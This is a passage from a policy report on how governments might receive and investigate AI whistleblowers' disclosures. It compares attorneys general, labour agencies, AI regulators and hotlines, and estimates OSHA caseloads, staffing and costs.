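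METR's investigators felt a similar pressure, although they don't work for a government. Wijk and colleagues write that METR relies on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They took no payment from OpenAI and stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this pressure, but an attorney general should not have to worry about whether the company will invite her back.

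Outside experts could cover many more fields, and an office that receives only a few reports a year would not have to employ a full-time biologist. But the experts who know a company's models best may be under contract to it or hope for its business. Ganz and Koch note that non-disclosure agreements can stop evaluation organisations from warning regulators about a client's model, and that California's legislators removed protections for these organisations from SB 53 at a late stage. LawAI adds that the act does not protect an evaluation provider from retaliation for taking part in a government investigation. An expert who helped the Attorney General could therefore lose other clients and have no claim under the act.

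Consulting an outside expert also tells one more person about the complaint. The field is so small that an expert who read the tester's full report might guess which company she worked for and perhaps who she was. The office could instead ask a general question, such as whether six weeks of training on biology papers would normally call for a new test, but it would need someone on staff who knew enough to write the question and understand the answer. The most practical arrangement for a state office is probably one or two in-house evaluators who handle intake and call in specialists for particular questions.

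### California's AI expert and the EU AI Office

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has started to build this kind of team. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reported in November 2025 that his office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws. In February 2026, Bonta told Reuters that he was strengthening in-house expertise through an AI oversight, accountability and regulation programme, according to *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (The Star, 2026). Neither account names the expert or confirms that anyone had started work.

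The state has also planned new posts for SB 53. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists eight at the California Department of Justice, which Bonta heads, and two at the Office of Emergency Services. The subcommittee approved both items 2–1 in May 2026. The agenda does not state whether any of the eight Department of Justice posts would go to engineers or scientists. If all eight went to lawyers, they could deal with the broken promise in the invented case but would need help with the danger.

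A separate bill, SB 69, would have required the department to recruit or train legal and technical staff with specialised knowledge of AI. According to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69* (2025), the department estimated that it would need 28 staff across several divisions, plus outside consultants to advise and train them. LegiScan's *CA SB69* (2025) shows that the committee held the bill on 29 August 2025.

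Bonta's experts would handle a broad range of cases. In the Reuters interview he also discussed chatbots that have sexual conversations with young people or tell them how to commit suicide. Investigating these chatbots takes some of the same skills as investigating the skipped test, but an expert on chatbots and children may know nothing about biological weapons. If the same few people handle both consumer complaints and whistleblowers' reports, an urgent disclosure could also have to wait while they work on a large lawsuit.

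The AI Act allows the EU AI Office to supplement its own staff by appointing independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. These can include members of a scientific panel, whose declarations of interests must be public. The office also took outside advice on its reporting channel, including from Ganz and Koch. The act does not set how many people with experience of model evaluation should work on whistleblowers' reports. The office clearly has the legal power to repeat the biological test in the invented case, but it is harder to judge from outside whether it has the capacity to do so.

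### Third Opinion: advice before a disclosure

Third Opinion, the AI Whistleblower Initiative's anonymous consultation service, could help the tester before she contacts any authority. Ganz and Koch write that the expert is "jointly selected", so she could presumably object to someone close to her employer.

The tester could ask whether further training on biology papers usually calls for a new weapons test. If the expert said no and explained why, the tester might decide that she had nothing to report. If the expert said yes, the tester could make a clearer report, and the answer might later help show that her belief was reasonable. To use the answer in a retaliation complaint, she would have to keep a copy and give up some of her anonymity.

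Third Opinion cannot replace an investigation. An expert who sees no confidential information can say what developers normally do but cannot check what this developer did. The service also has no power to demand the March results or protect the tester's job. Its advice would be most useful to an insider who is unsure whether a result is alarming, and less useful to one who already knows and needs someone to act.

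## Budgets and workloads: what an adequate channel costs

A receiving body with the right powers and one or two good evaluators can still fail if it has too few people for the work. OSHA publishes its whistleblower staffing, budget and caseload every year, so it offers the best evidence of how these affect one another.

### OSHA's whistleblower staff

The law firm Conn Maciel Carey reports in *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections* that OSHA's whistleblower programme shrank from 145 full-time staff in 2023 to 114 in 2025. The agency docketed 3,352 complaints in 2025, compared with an average of 3,027 a year from 2018 to 2023.

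OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* confirms the 145 and the 3,352 but gives two different figures for 2025 staff. The programme's five-year history lists 114, while the main budget table lists 141 and labels it actual.

The figure of 141 staff for 2025 is probably right, so the fall to 114 probably came in 2026. Congress provided $17.1 million for the programme's permanent staff in 2025, which is about $122,000 each for 141 people or $150,000 each for 114. The 2026 average was $129,000, closer to the first figure. Staff completed 3,245 investigations in 2025, or 23 each if there were 141 people, and OSHA planned for the same rate from 114 people in 2026. On this reading, the programme lost almost a fifth of its staff in one year. Its budget fell from $26.0 million to $22.5 million.

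The Department of Labor also has fewer lawyers and judges to handle complaints after they leave OSHA. Its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* lists 412 posts in legal services for 2026, down from 492 in 2025. Adjudication posts, excluding those for coal miners' lung disease claims, fell from 128 to 103. Only some of these staff work on retaliation, but if Congress paid for more investigators and no more lawyers or judges, part of the queue might move to the next stage.

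### The proposed Office of Civil Rights

The Trump administration's 2027 budget request would split OSHA's whistleblower programme. OSHA would keep 76 posts and continue to handle complaints under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which make up about 70% of the whistleblower complaints it receives. The other 38 posts would move to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Department of Labor, which would take over enforcement of the 24 other whistleblower laws. The new office would have 110 posts and $35.4 million. It would also handle discrimination complaints from the department's own staff and check that federal contractors meet their duties to veterans and disabled workers.

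If Congress passed the Senate's AI bill, retaliation complaints from AI staff would probably go to the new office too, because the bill assigns them to the Secretary of Labor rather than to OSHA. That could help them if, as the Department of Labor argues, the office can more easily hire and develop investigators with expertise in particular laws, "including complex financial statutes". But the department also plans to cross-train staff across all the office's programmes, so an investigator might switch between a Sarbanes-Oxley claim, a veteran's complaint and a dismissed AI tester's case. The office has no performance measures for whistleblower cases yet.

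Its budget table also lists only pay and benefits, not travel, equipment or outside experts. Average pay would be about $206,000, compared with $129,000 in OSHA's whistleblower programme. That would be enough to attract some specialists, but the numbers look more like placeholders than a hiring plan.

If 30% of docketed cases left OSHA with the 38 posts, each person in those posts would receive about 26 new cases a year, compared with 31 for each person who stayed. These caseloads do not support the prediction of Richard Miller, a former labor policy director for House Democrats, who told Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* (2026) that the cases leaving OSHA "are going to rot" in a smaller office with a fraction of the money.

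But some cases take more work than others. If each transferred case took twice as much work as a safety case, a third of the staff would have 46% of the work. Twice as much is the low end of what OSHA officials told GAO about Sarbanes-Oxley cases. OSHA can currently move investigators between the two kinds of case as needed, which would be harder with two separate offices.

Some complaints would belong to both offices. A data-centre technician might report dangerous wiring and a security weakness that exposes a company's models, and then lose her job. Conn Maciel Carey notes that the department has not explained how the two offices would share such a case.

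Lawyers told Bloomberg Law that the Secretary of Labor may not need permission from Congress to reassign responsibility for the whistleblower laws. Moving the money could be harder, because the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* tells agencies to explain any proposed transfer thoroughly. However, the bill it accompanies has not passed.

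Congress had not settled the matter by early December 2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the department's budget by 34 votes to 28 on 9 June, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill would give OSHA $576.9 million, slightly less than the $582.4 million the administration requested and well below the current $629.3 million, according to Safety+Health's *House Appropriations Committee approves bill that would cut safety agency budgets*. A summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats shows that the bill would also end funding for the office that now monitors federal contractors, and that the new Office of Civil Rights would take over that office's remaining duties.

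The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill on 16 November. Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026) reported that spending was frozen at the previous year's level until 11 December. Senator Patty Murray, who is likely to oversee appropriations in the new Senate, had promised to throw the president's budget "in the trash" and later wanted to extend the freeze until Democrats took control. The National Law Review's *Beltway Buzz, December 4, 2026* (2026) still listed government funding as a major unresolved issue.

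### How delay creates caseload

The number of cases open at any time depends on how many arrive and how long each one takes:

open cases = cases arriving per year × average duration in years

If 120 cases arrive each year and each takes a month, about 10 are open at once. If each takes a year, 120 are open, even with the same number of complaints. This relationship, known in queueing theory as Little's law, holds as long as the number of open cases is fairly stable.

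OSHA received 3,352 new cases in 2025. If cases stay open for an average of 284 days, as they did in 2018, about 2,600 are open at any time (3,352 × 284 ÷ 365), or 23 for each of 114 staff. Investigators told the Labor Department's Inspector General that they could handle no more than 20 well.

This calculation mixes figures from different years and counts all staff as investigators. According to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Needs to Improve Its Handling of Whistleblower Complaints During the Pandemic* (2020), OSHA had 77 investigators in February 2020, 64% of the programme's 120 full-time staff. The others presumably managed or supported them.

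Using only figures from fiscal year 2018 avoids both problems. Bloomberg Law's *Whistleblower Complaints Up; Investigator Count Down* (2019) reported that OSHA opened 3,007 investigations that year, took an average of 284 days per case and ended the year with 76 investigators. The formula gives about 2,340 open cases, or 31 per investigator. That caseload is close to the national average of 27 that auditors found for 2012 to 2018, so the method seems sound.

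A newer estimate is possible, but less certain. For 2025, OSHA's budget request gives the average age of open cases, 151 days, rather than the average duration of investigations. The 151 days cannot simply replace the 284, because open cases will get older before they close, while slow cases are more likely than quick ones to be open on any given day, which raises the average age.

OSHA reports that its inventory of cases grew by 7% in 2025, when it docketed 107 more cases than it completed. If those 107 cases account for the 7% growth, OSHA had about 1,500 open cases at the start of the year and 1,600 at the end. The average case would then have lasted just under six months.

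| Figures used | New cases a year | Average duration | Open cases | Cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 cases, 2018 duration | 3,352 | 284 days | About 2,600 | 23 for each of 114 staff |
| Fiscal year 2018 | 3,007 | 284 days | About 2,340 | 31 for each of 76 investigators |
| Fiscal year 2025 (estimate) | 3,352 | About 175 days | About 1,600 | 18 to 22 per investigator |

The last row assumes that 64% of staff were still investigators, which gives 73 investigators if the programme had 114 people and 90 if it had 141.

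OSHA therefore seems to have become much faster since 2018, and its caseload may now be close to the limit of 20 open cases per investigator. The improvement may not last, because OSHA planned to complete only 2,574 cases in fiscal year 2026. If it docketed as many new cases as the year before, it would end the year with about 2,400 open cases, or 33 for each of 73 investigators. The plan may be too pessimistic, since OSHA tends to set easy targets. In 2025 it aimed to keep the average age of open cases below 300 days, and the actual average was 151.

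The evidence for a limit of 20 cases per investigator is weak because it comes from interviews with three investigators and one regional supervisor. To handle 1,600 open cases, OSHA would need 80 investigators at 20 cases each, or between 200 and 270 at the six to eight cases each that a 2009 study recommended.

A heavy caseload can also delay investigations. The investigators told the auditors that they screened new complaints before working on open cases. When complaints rose by 30% in the first four months of the pandemic, they put off open investigations. The San Francisco region had the heaviest load, with 94 new complaints per investigator in those four months. An AI receiving body could avoid this by having separate staff for triage, so that a large number of weak reports would not interrupt a serious investigation.

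Besides hiring more staff, an agency can reduce delays by changing how it handles cases. In 2025 OSHA set up two special teams to work on old cases, and the backlog of the oldest ones fell by 24%. It also introduced automated tracking and a new procedure for workers who ask its national office to review the dismissal of their complaints, and the average age of pending reviews fell from 332 days to 85. These figures measure only speed, which OSHA could also have gained by skipping interviews, a fault that auditors had often found in its earlier investigations.

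### An estimate for a small AI channel

No AI receiving body has published its workload, so the estimate below rests on assumptions:

- 200 disclosures arrive each year;
- triage takes 6 hours per disclosure;
- the office investigates 20% of them, at 400 hours each;
- each member of staff works 1,500 hours a year on cases, after leave, training and administration.

Triage takes 1,200 hours and the 40 investigations take 16,000. The total of 17,200 hours requires about 11.5 full-time staff. The next table uses different assumptions.

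| Scenario | Disclosures | Triage hours each | Investigations | Hours per investigation | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 200 | 6 | 40 | 400 | 11.5 |
| Fewer disclosures | 50 | 6 | 10 | 400 | 2.9 |
| Fewer investigations | 200 | 6 | 20 | 400 | 6.1 |
| Slower triage | 200 | 12 | 40 | 400 | 12.3 |
| Longer investigations | 200 | 6 | 40 | 800 | 22.1 |
| Many weak reports | 2,000 | 6 | 40 | 400 | 18.7 |

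In the starting estimate, triage needs less than one full-time person, so having technical experts read every report would be cheap. Investigations account for 93% of the hours, and total hours depend mainly on how many investigations the office opens and how long they take.

Two hundred disclosures a year is probably too many for one state. If Koch's few thousand well-placed insiders worldwide number 4,000, one in twenty would have to report to that state every year. The number would be more realistic for an office that also accepted reports from the public.

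The 400 hours are easier to defend for a complicated case. If the three outsiders who studied OpenAI's agents had worked full time for the four weeks their study took, they would have spent about 480 hours. The hypothetical case of the skipped test might take less time if the office wanted to prove only the broken promise, and more if biologists had to repeat the test. OSHA spends far less time on a retaliation complaint. Even if each investigator spent 1,500 hours a year solely on these complaints, they would have averaged only about 35 to 40 hours per case completed in 2025.

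A small channel also needs more staff than its total hours of work would require. Three people could in theory handle 50 disclosures a year, but they could hardly include a lawyer, an evaluator, a biologist, a security specialist and a forensic expert.

OSHA's whistleblower programme costs about $197,000 per post in 2026, including overheads. At that rate, 11.5 staff would cost about $2.3 million a year. If four of them were AI engineers paid the self-reported Anthropic median of about $557,000, the total would rise to about $3.7 million. A government office cannot offer equity, and if it matched only the cash half of that pay, the total would be about $2.6 million.

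Few governments would pay even the cash half, and good candidates may not want the job anyway. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes a newspaper report that nearly 70% of people with doctorates in AI go into private industry, up from 21% two decades earlier. Some candidates would accept lower pay for work they consider important, but an office that relied on them might struggle to replace anyone who left.

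Computing could cost as much as several salaries. If four of the 40 annual investigations each needed $400,000 of computing credits, as the OpenAI study did, they would add $1.6 million and bring the annual cost to between $3.9 million and $5.3 million.

### What California has planned

Under the version of SB 53 that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in April 2025, work on a public computing cluster would begin only after the legislature had funded it. The bill's other main part, the whistleblower provisions, carried no such condition, so it could take effect before anyone had paid for staff to read the reports.

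The bill instead relied on the Attorney General's existing hotline. State law already required the office to run it and to keep callers' identities confidential during the initial review, so the hotline was a cheap way to receive reports. But it did not help the office understand them, and according to the same analysis, most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate advanced AI models without help from insiders.

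The ten posts that California later planned for SB 53 would cost about $2 million a year at OSHA's average cost per post, which is only a rough guide to California's costs.

The eight people at the California Department of Justice, working 1,500 hours each, could triage 200 disclosures and complete 27 investigations of 400 hours each. That staffing would be generous if they only handled whistleblowers' reports, but the department also has to enforce the act's transparency rules. The 28 staff it wanted for SB 69 would have done a wider range of AI work, so the two estimates do not conflict.

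### Appropriations, industry fees and penalties

Congress funds OSHA's whistleblower programme through yearly appropriations. This money pays investigators directly and does not depend on the companies they investigate, but it does not grow automatically with the workload. The programme received $17.5 million in both 2015 and 2019, according to Bloomberg Law, and $22.5 million in 2026, up 29% before inflation. Complaints rose 91% between 2014 and 2025, from 7,408 to 14,125.

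The Department of Labor describes the same problem in its visa work, which it funds mostly from appropriations. Over ten years, applications for one type of visa tripled and those for another more than doubled, while funding fell by 9% after adjusting for inflation.

Appropriations can also stop. Education Week notes that agencies without a finalised budget had to shut down for 43 days in autumn 2025. The aviation statute gives the Department of Labor 60 days to investigate a complaint, so an AI worker who complained under the Senate bill on the first day of a similar shutdown could lose most of that time.

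Congress can ring-fence an appropriation so that the agency may spend it only on a named programme. OSHA's proposed budget reserves at least $3.5 million for its Voluntary Protection Programs, under which employers cooperate with the agency on safety, but sets no minimum for whistleblower investigations. A minimum would stop managers from spending the money on something else, though Congress could still lower the amount the next year.

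Industry fees could pay for investigators at an AI channel, and could grow with the number of companies or their revenue. OSHA already collects and keeps fees from the private laboratories it recognises to test equipment for safety. An expense of $2.3 million would be small for companies with revenue above $500 million, but very few companies might be paying. LawAI's list of large developers included only OpenAI in January 2026, so a fee on large developers would have made the office dependent on a single company.

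Setting company fees by a fixed legal formula would make this funding less dangerous, because a company could not withhold money from an office that was investigating it. The formula should not depend on how many reports a company's staff make, since that would give the company another reason to discourage reporting. The legislature would also have to let the office spend the fees without waiting for a new budget each year, or a delayed budget could still close the office.

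The SEC pays whistleblower awards from a fund financed by penalties, but it pays the lawyers who sort tips from its ordinary budget. A similar fund for AI would encourage more people to report without adding staff to read their reports, so it might slow triage. The amount the SEC awards also varies widely, and fell by about 90% between 2023 and 2025.

Penalties under SB 53 would be a poor way to pay investigators. The maximum is $1 million per violation, so an office costing $2.3 million would need penalties from at least three violations every year, even if courts always imposed the maximum. In a year when companies obeyed the law, the office would have no income but would still have reports to read. It would also have a financial reason to prioritize a missing document that could bring a fine over a dangerous model that broke no rule. Penalties are better suited to paying awards, because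 when little money comes in, an office can delay or reduce awards without losing its investigators.

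## Policy proposals: which institution should receive complaints

The cost of a complaint channel depends partly on whether it requires a new office or a few more staff in an existing one. Reformers have suggested five kinds of institution: a labour agency, an attorney general, an AI regulator or public AI institute, a single whistleblower office for the whole industry, and an independent hotline. They have little research to draw on. Beri and Baker knew of only one other paper on AI whistleblower policy, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical than their own. Nobody appears to have compared how two of these institutions handle the same kind of AI report, so the choice rests on each institution's legal powers, the record of older programmes and a fair amount of judgement.

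### Labour agencies and attorneys general

Under S. 1792, the Senate's AI bill, the Department of Labor would decide retaliation complaints. The bill's supporters include the National Whistleblower Center and the Government Accountability Project, according to The Legal 500. The department already has investigators and a complaint procedure, can order companies to reinstate workers, and lets workers file without a lawyer. LawAI considers protections of this kind "minimally burdensome, easy to implement and enforce". The burden on companies would be very small, but the record of the department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) gives less reason to expect easy enforcement.

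A labour agency is poorly suited to receive disclosures, because it cannot judge whether a model is dangerous or make the company fix it. California and New York instead direct disclosures to their attorneys general, who can demand documents and sue. Every state has such an office, so this is probably the cheapest way to get disclosures to someone with real legal powers, but it works badly for dangers that break no law.

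Expertise is also hard to spread across fifty state offices. If each office hired two people who had run model evaluations, the states would need 100 such people, most of whom would see very few reports. Several states could share a team instead, if their laws let them exchange confidential reports.

Voters elect most state attorneys general, so an office's priorities can change while a case is open. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won the office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November 2026. A tester who trusts the current attorney general cannot be sure that the next one will take an interest in her report.

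### An AI regulator or a public institute

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approval regulation, under which a developer would need a regulator's permission before releasing a model. It also recommends extra protections and rewards for staff who report dangerous activities to the government. The two ideas fit together well, because a regulator that could withhold approval until it had checked a tester's report would have leverage like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's over a power plant. This would be the strongest of the five designs for handling disclosures, but Congress has not created such a regulator, and AI staff need somewhere to report in the meantime.

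LawAI suggested an existing federal agency, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. At the time, the bureau was responsible for gathering information that the Biden administration required from frontier developers, so its staff would have had experience with AI secrets. The suggestion depended on those requirements continuing in some form.

The bureau is a more obvious recipient for reports of chip smuggling, because it already has a rule to enforce. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 bill covering such reports, draws on the SEC's whistleblower programme and would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*. Assessing a smuggling report may take only shipping records and a customs expert, so handling these reports well would be weak evidence that the bureau could handle a report about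 a worrying biology evaluation.

A public institute that tests models would understand the evaluation much better. Olson (2024), in *AI Whistleblowers Are Stepping Up. It's About Time*, asked whom AI whistleblowers could turn to, and was encouraged by the growing influence of a safety group backed by the British government. Such an institute could tell a tester within days whether her result was unusual. But it would normally have to refer the case elsewhere for enforcement, and it usually needs companies' consent to test their models.

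### One office for the whole industry

Beri and Baker want a central office that would receive, sort and investigate reports from across the AI industry. An employee would not have to work out whether her concern was a matter for a consumer agency, a securities regulator or the police. The office could also gather enough cases to keep specialists busy. Their ten recommendations cover five subjects:

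- **Rewards:** pay whistleblowers a large share of any penalty, and set penalties high enough that breaking the law does not pay.
- **Protection:** forbid retaliation, and offer witness protection to people who receive threats of violence.
- **Anonymity:** accept anonymous reports through a lawyer or an online platform, and secure the office's own computers.
- **Staffing:** give the office enough people and money to process reports well.
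- **Trust and advice:** publicise the programme, win endorsements from officials and industry leaders, and advise people who are unsure whether to report.

Beri and Baker suggest witness protection for whistleblowers. At least four of the 30 whistleblowers in the study received death threats, and three of those worked for private companies. Beri and Baker also suggest S visas, which the United States gives to foreign informants, for people who report violations from abroad.

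Rewards are the most ambitious part of the proposal. In the case studies, 26 of the 30 whistleblowers had a moral motive and 8 had a financial one. Only 4 had used a legal process that could have paid them, so these cases provide little evidence about whether rewards work. Beri and Baker rely instead on the SEC's experience and on a review of experiments by Niklas Wallmeier (2023), which found that money makes people more likely to report. The experiments give conflicting results on whether it also weakens moral motives.

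One proposal would pay AI whistleblowers a larger share of the penalty than the SEC's 10% to 30%, unless the penalty were very large, because someone who leaves a top AI company may give up a fortune. The reward must stay below the penalty. If a $10 million fine brought a $12 million reward, the company and the whistleblower could arrange a violation and split the extra $2 million.

The size of the penalty also matters for deterrence. If a company gains $50 million by skipping a safety test and has a 10% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $500 million to make the violation unprofitable on average. If whistleblowers raised the chance to 50%, that threshold would fall to $100 million. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too low in either case. Thirty percent of that maximum would be $300,000, or about six months' pay for an engineer earning Anthropic's self-reported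 median.

A reward programme needs a law with substantial penalties behind it. National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that Congress typically offers awards only when it sets overarching standards for an industry, and that S. 1792 provides double back pay but no awards. The agency running the programme also has to bring cases. By March 2026, the SEC under its current chairman had brought only one AI-related fraud case, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026).

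Rewards may also attract false reports. Beri and Baker reply that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. If false reports often succeeded, companies would expect fines whether or not they obeyed the law, and would have less reason to obey it. This answer works only if the office can tell true reports from false ones, which again requires technical staff.

The advice service would help people decide whether they had reasonable cause to report, but an official opinion could later hurt the person who asked for it. If an adviser told a tester that her concern was unfounded and she reported it anyway, her employer might use the advice to argue that her belief was unreasonable. The law would need to keep these conversations confidential, and the advisers should not work on the investigation.

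Beri and Baker's evidence is about what encourages people to report. They expressly leave aside how an office should process reports, and none of their data compares a central office with several separate ones. Their study is therefore much more useful for deciding what features a channel should have than for deciding whether the industry should have only one.

A single office would also receive complaints far outside catastrophic risk. Bloomberg Government lists biased hiring software, energy costs and harm to children's mental health among the problems that insiders might report. The office would have to refer most of these elsewhere or need a very broad mandate, which other agencies might resist. In a minor precedent, some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues.

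### An independent expert hotline

The signatories of the 2024 open letter asked for an independent body of this kind. A full hotline would go further than Third Opinion by accepting confidential evidence, having experts assess it, and passing serious cases to an authority. It could start without waiting for Congress, and employees who distrust the government might use it.

American law makes it risky for an employee to report to a nonprofit hotline. Wilson and colleagues divide the recipients of disclosures into the employer, government bodies and the public, which includes everyone outside the company and the relevant government bodies. A nonprofit hotline would therefore count as a public recipient, much like a newspaper. Ganz and Koch do not recommend that American legislators protect public disclosures, because such protection would be unprecedented in the United States. The federal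 immunity for revealing trade secrets would probably not help the employee either, unless she reported through a lawyer.

A hotline could employ lawyers to take the first call, which might bring some reports within that immunity. Legislators could solve more of the problem by naming the hotline as a protected recipient. They would also have to decide who would fund it, since a company would probably dispute the findings of a hotline funded by its critics, and employees would distrust one funded by the company.

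The table compares the designs, with regulators and institutes on separate rows because their powers differ so much.

| Design | AI expertise | Power to act | Independence | Confidentiality | Speed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour agency | Low | Strong on retaliation, none on the danger | Good | Employer learns the worker's name | Often slow | More investigators |
| Attorney general | Low, but growing in two states | Documents and lawsuits if a law is broken | Depends on an elected official | Possible | Unknown | A few specialists |
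| AI regulator | High | Strongest, if it can withhold approval | May grow close to companies | Possible | Fast if it has inspectors | A new agency |
| Public AI institute | High | Usually none | Often needs companies' consent | Used to handling secrets | Fast to assess, slow to act | Modest |
| Single AI office | High if well funded | Depends on the law behind it | Depends on its funding | One place to secure | Depends on staff | Several million dollars a year |
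| Independent hotline | High | None | Depends on its funder | Weak legal protection | Fast to assess | Modest |

### Expertise for every recipient

In their guide to AI whistleblowing law, Ganz and Koch propose letting staff report to an attorney general, a regulator, the police or a member of Congress, rather than to a single institution. They would require any agency that receives AI disclosures to have technical expertise or "ready access" to it. They add that having an agency with the power to act is as important as protection from retaliation.

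Ganz and Koch's argument starts from the gap between what insiders and outsiders know. They claim that few outsiders understand AI companies' technology and culture, citing "Silicon Sentinels" (2025), a law review article by Green-Lowe, Fehrenbach and Reddish on using whistleblower protections to manage that gap. If they are right, a regulator with excellent legal powers could still misread the evidence. This doesn't mean that every agency needs its own engineers, and Ganz and Koch do not ask for that.

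"Ready access" is a sensible standard but easy to evade. An agency could claim to meet it by having the phone number of an outside expert who might be unavailable when needed. Legislators could make the duty measurable, for example by requiring someone with experience of model evaluation to read every AI disclosure within three working days. Because this reading takes little time, several agencies could share two readers so that one is always available.

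Sharing readers between agencies would work less well for long investigations, because one urgent case could occupy both readers for months. The agencies would need a reserve budget for outside specialists and an agreement on whose case takes priority.

### Splitting the two jobs

In a split design, technical staff assess the danger and a labour agency or court decides whether the employer retaliated. Aviation and nuclear power already work this way, and S. 1792 would create the retaliation half of this arrangement for AI. The office Beri and Baker propose comes closest to combining the two jobs, since they want the ban on retaliation to be "*proactively* enforced".

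Besides the difference in skills, impartiality is a good reason to have separate bodies handle a tester's safety complaint and her complaint about being dismissed. An office building a case against a company may depend on the dismissed tester as its main witness, which makes it hard for that office to judge her dismissal neutrally. It might also lose sympathy for her if her report proved wrong, although the law protects reasonable mistakes. A labour agency has no such stake in whether the model is dangerous.

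The two offices could cooperate as follows:

1. The tester sends her disclosure to the technical office and receives a dated receipt with a private code.
2. The technical office assesses the danger under a case number and keeps her name in a separate file.
3. If the company dismisses her, she files a retaliation complaint with the labour agency and uses the receipt to prove what she reported and when.
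4. The labour agency asks the technical office whether a competent person with her information could have believed what she reported.
5. The technical office answers that question by a fixed date, without waiting to finish its own investigation.

The receipt matters most for someone who reported anonymously. Without it, she might be unable to prove that she wrote to the technical office. Even with the receipt, she would have to show in a retaliation case that her employer knew or suspected she had reported, which is harder if she stayed anonymous.

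Filing a complaint with the labour agency would end the whistleblower's anonymity, and the employer could learn of an investigation from its copy of the complaint. The agency should therefore check with the technical office before writing to the employer, as OSHA can already do when a partner agency plans an inspection.

The answer in the fourth step should leave out the technical office's final view of the model. It should also leave out the names of any other employees who reported the same problem, even if the company's lawyers demand the whole file.

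The clearest drawback is that the worker has to file twice. She may assume that her report to an attorney general also covers her dismissal, and learn that it doesn't only after the 90-day deadline has passed. A law could fix this by treating a complaint to either office as filed with both.

Ganz and Koch point out that many AI workers in the United States are not citizens and may have to leave if they lose their jobs. They propose letting whistleblowers stay temporarily where there is reasonable cause to believe that "the disclosed behaviour occurred". A worker's right to stay might then depend on whether the technical office could assess her disclosure before her visa ran out. A test of whether there is reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated would avoid this problem and also cover workers who were honestly mistaken.

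### How reports get lost

LawAI, commenting on a draft of the California report by Bommasani and colleagues, warned that there might be no clear chain of command for processing a disclosure, sharing it securely and getting it to people who could act on it. Officials might then underuse or ignore important information.

A report can get lost even when every office follows its rules. For example, a contractor might tell a consumer agency that an AI model can help with cyberattacks. The agency refers her to the attorney general, whose staff find no violation and forward the report to a federal office, which files it because it has no authority over AI models. If each transfer has a 10% chance of losing a report, three transfers leave about a 27% chance that it gets lost.

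Reports can also lose their meaning when more than one office handles them. An official who removes a tester's name might also remove the model's version number, because only her team used that version, and the next reader could be unable to tell which test she meant. Two employees might report different halves of the same problem to different offices, and neither office might think its half is urgent.

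The simplest safeguard is to keep the first office responsible until another accepts the case in writing. If none accepts within, say, ten working days, a named senior official would have to decide who handles it. The first office should also ask the tester before sharing her identity, unless delay would endanger lives, and should tell her where the report has gone. An anonymous portal with a reply function lets the office tell her this without learning her name.

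LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) proposes a designated state hotline or office, partly because companies would know their secrets were handled securely. Elsewhere LawAI suggests that if companies feared leaks, legislators could protect only people who report to that office. Fewer copies of company secrets would then circulate, but an employee would have no protected alternative if the office ignored her. The EU's rule addresses that problem by protecting people who go public after an authority misses its deadline, but it gives companies less certainty.

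### Which remedies would help workers win

A better recipient for disclosures would do little for a worker who has lost her job and cannot prove why. Reformers have proposed several changes to how retaliation complaints are handled, but some would help more workers win without making the decisions more accurate.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Change of law? | Public money? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
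| Kick-out to court | Delay and weak investigations | Yes | Little | Better evidence for workers with lawyers |
| Contributing-factor test | A heavy burden of proof | Yes | For training | More valid claims, but little sign of more wins at OSHA |
| Presumption of retaliation | Missing evidence | Yes | Little | More wins; accuracy could rise or fall |
| Temporary reinstatement | Hardship while waiting | Often | Little | More settlements, including of weak claims |
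| Deadlines | Delay | OSHA has them already | Yes | Little without more staff |
| Published outcomes | Errors that outsiders cannot see | Not usually | A little | No direct effect on wins |
| Specialist investigators | Disputes about technical work | No | Yes | Better accuracy; wins could go either way |

A kick-out saves time, and it also lets the worker's lawyer demand internal messages in court and question witnesses whom an investigator never called. AI staff might find a lawyer more easily than most workers because so much money is at stake, though a contractor on a modest wage would be a much less attractive client. Based on Anthropic's self-reported median pay, double back pay for one year would be about $1.1 million. If it covered only salary, it would be roughly $480,000 to $620,000, which is why Ganz and Koch want the law to mention equity explicitly.

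The contributing-factor test is necessary for cases with mixed motives, but the Sarbanes-Oxley figures show that it has not produced high success rates by itself. Congress should not expect much from copying it into an AI law unless someone also checks how investigators apply it.

Ganz and Koch go further and propose presuming retaliation whenever an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of a protected act, as California now does under some of its laws. Such a rule could help the safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, if her objections counted as protected, because OpenAI would have to prove its stated reason for dismissing her.

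Whether this leads to better decisions depends on who has the missing evidence. In a hypothetical group of 100 testers dismissed within 90 days of a disclosure, the disclosure contributed to 40 of the dismissals, and the evidence is clear in half of the good claims and half of the bad ones.

- Without a presumption, workers lose the unclear cases. Twenty win, and 80 of the 100 decisions are correct.
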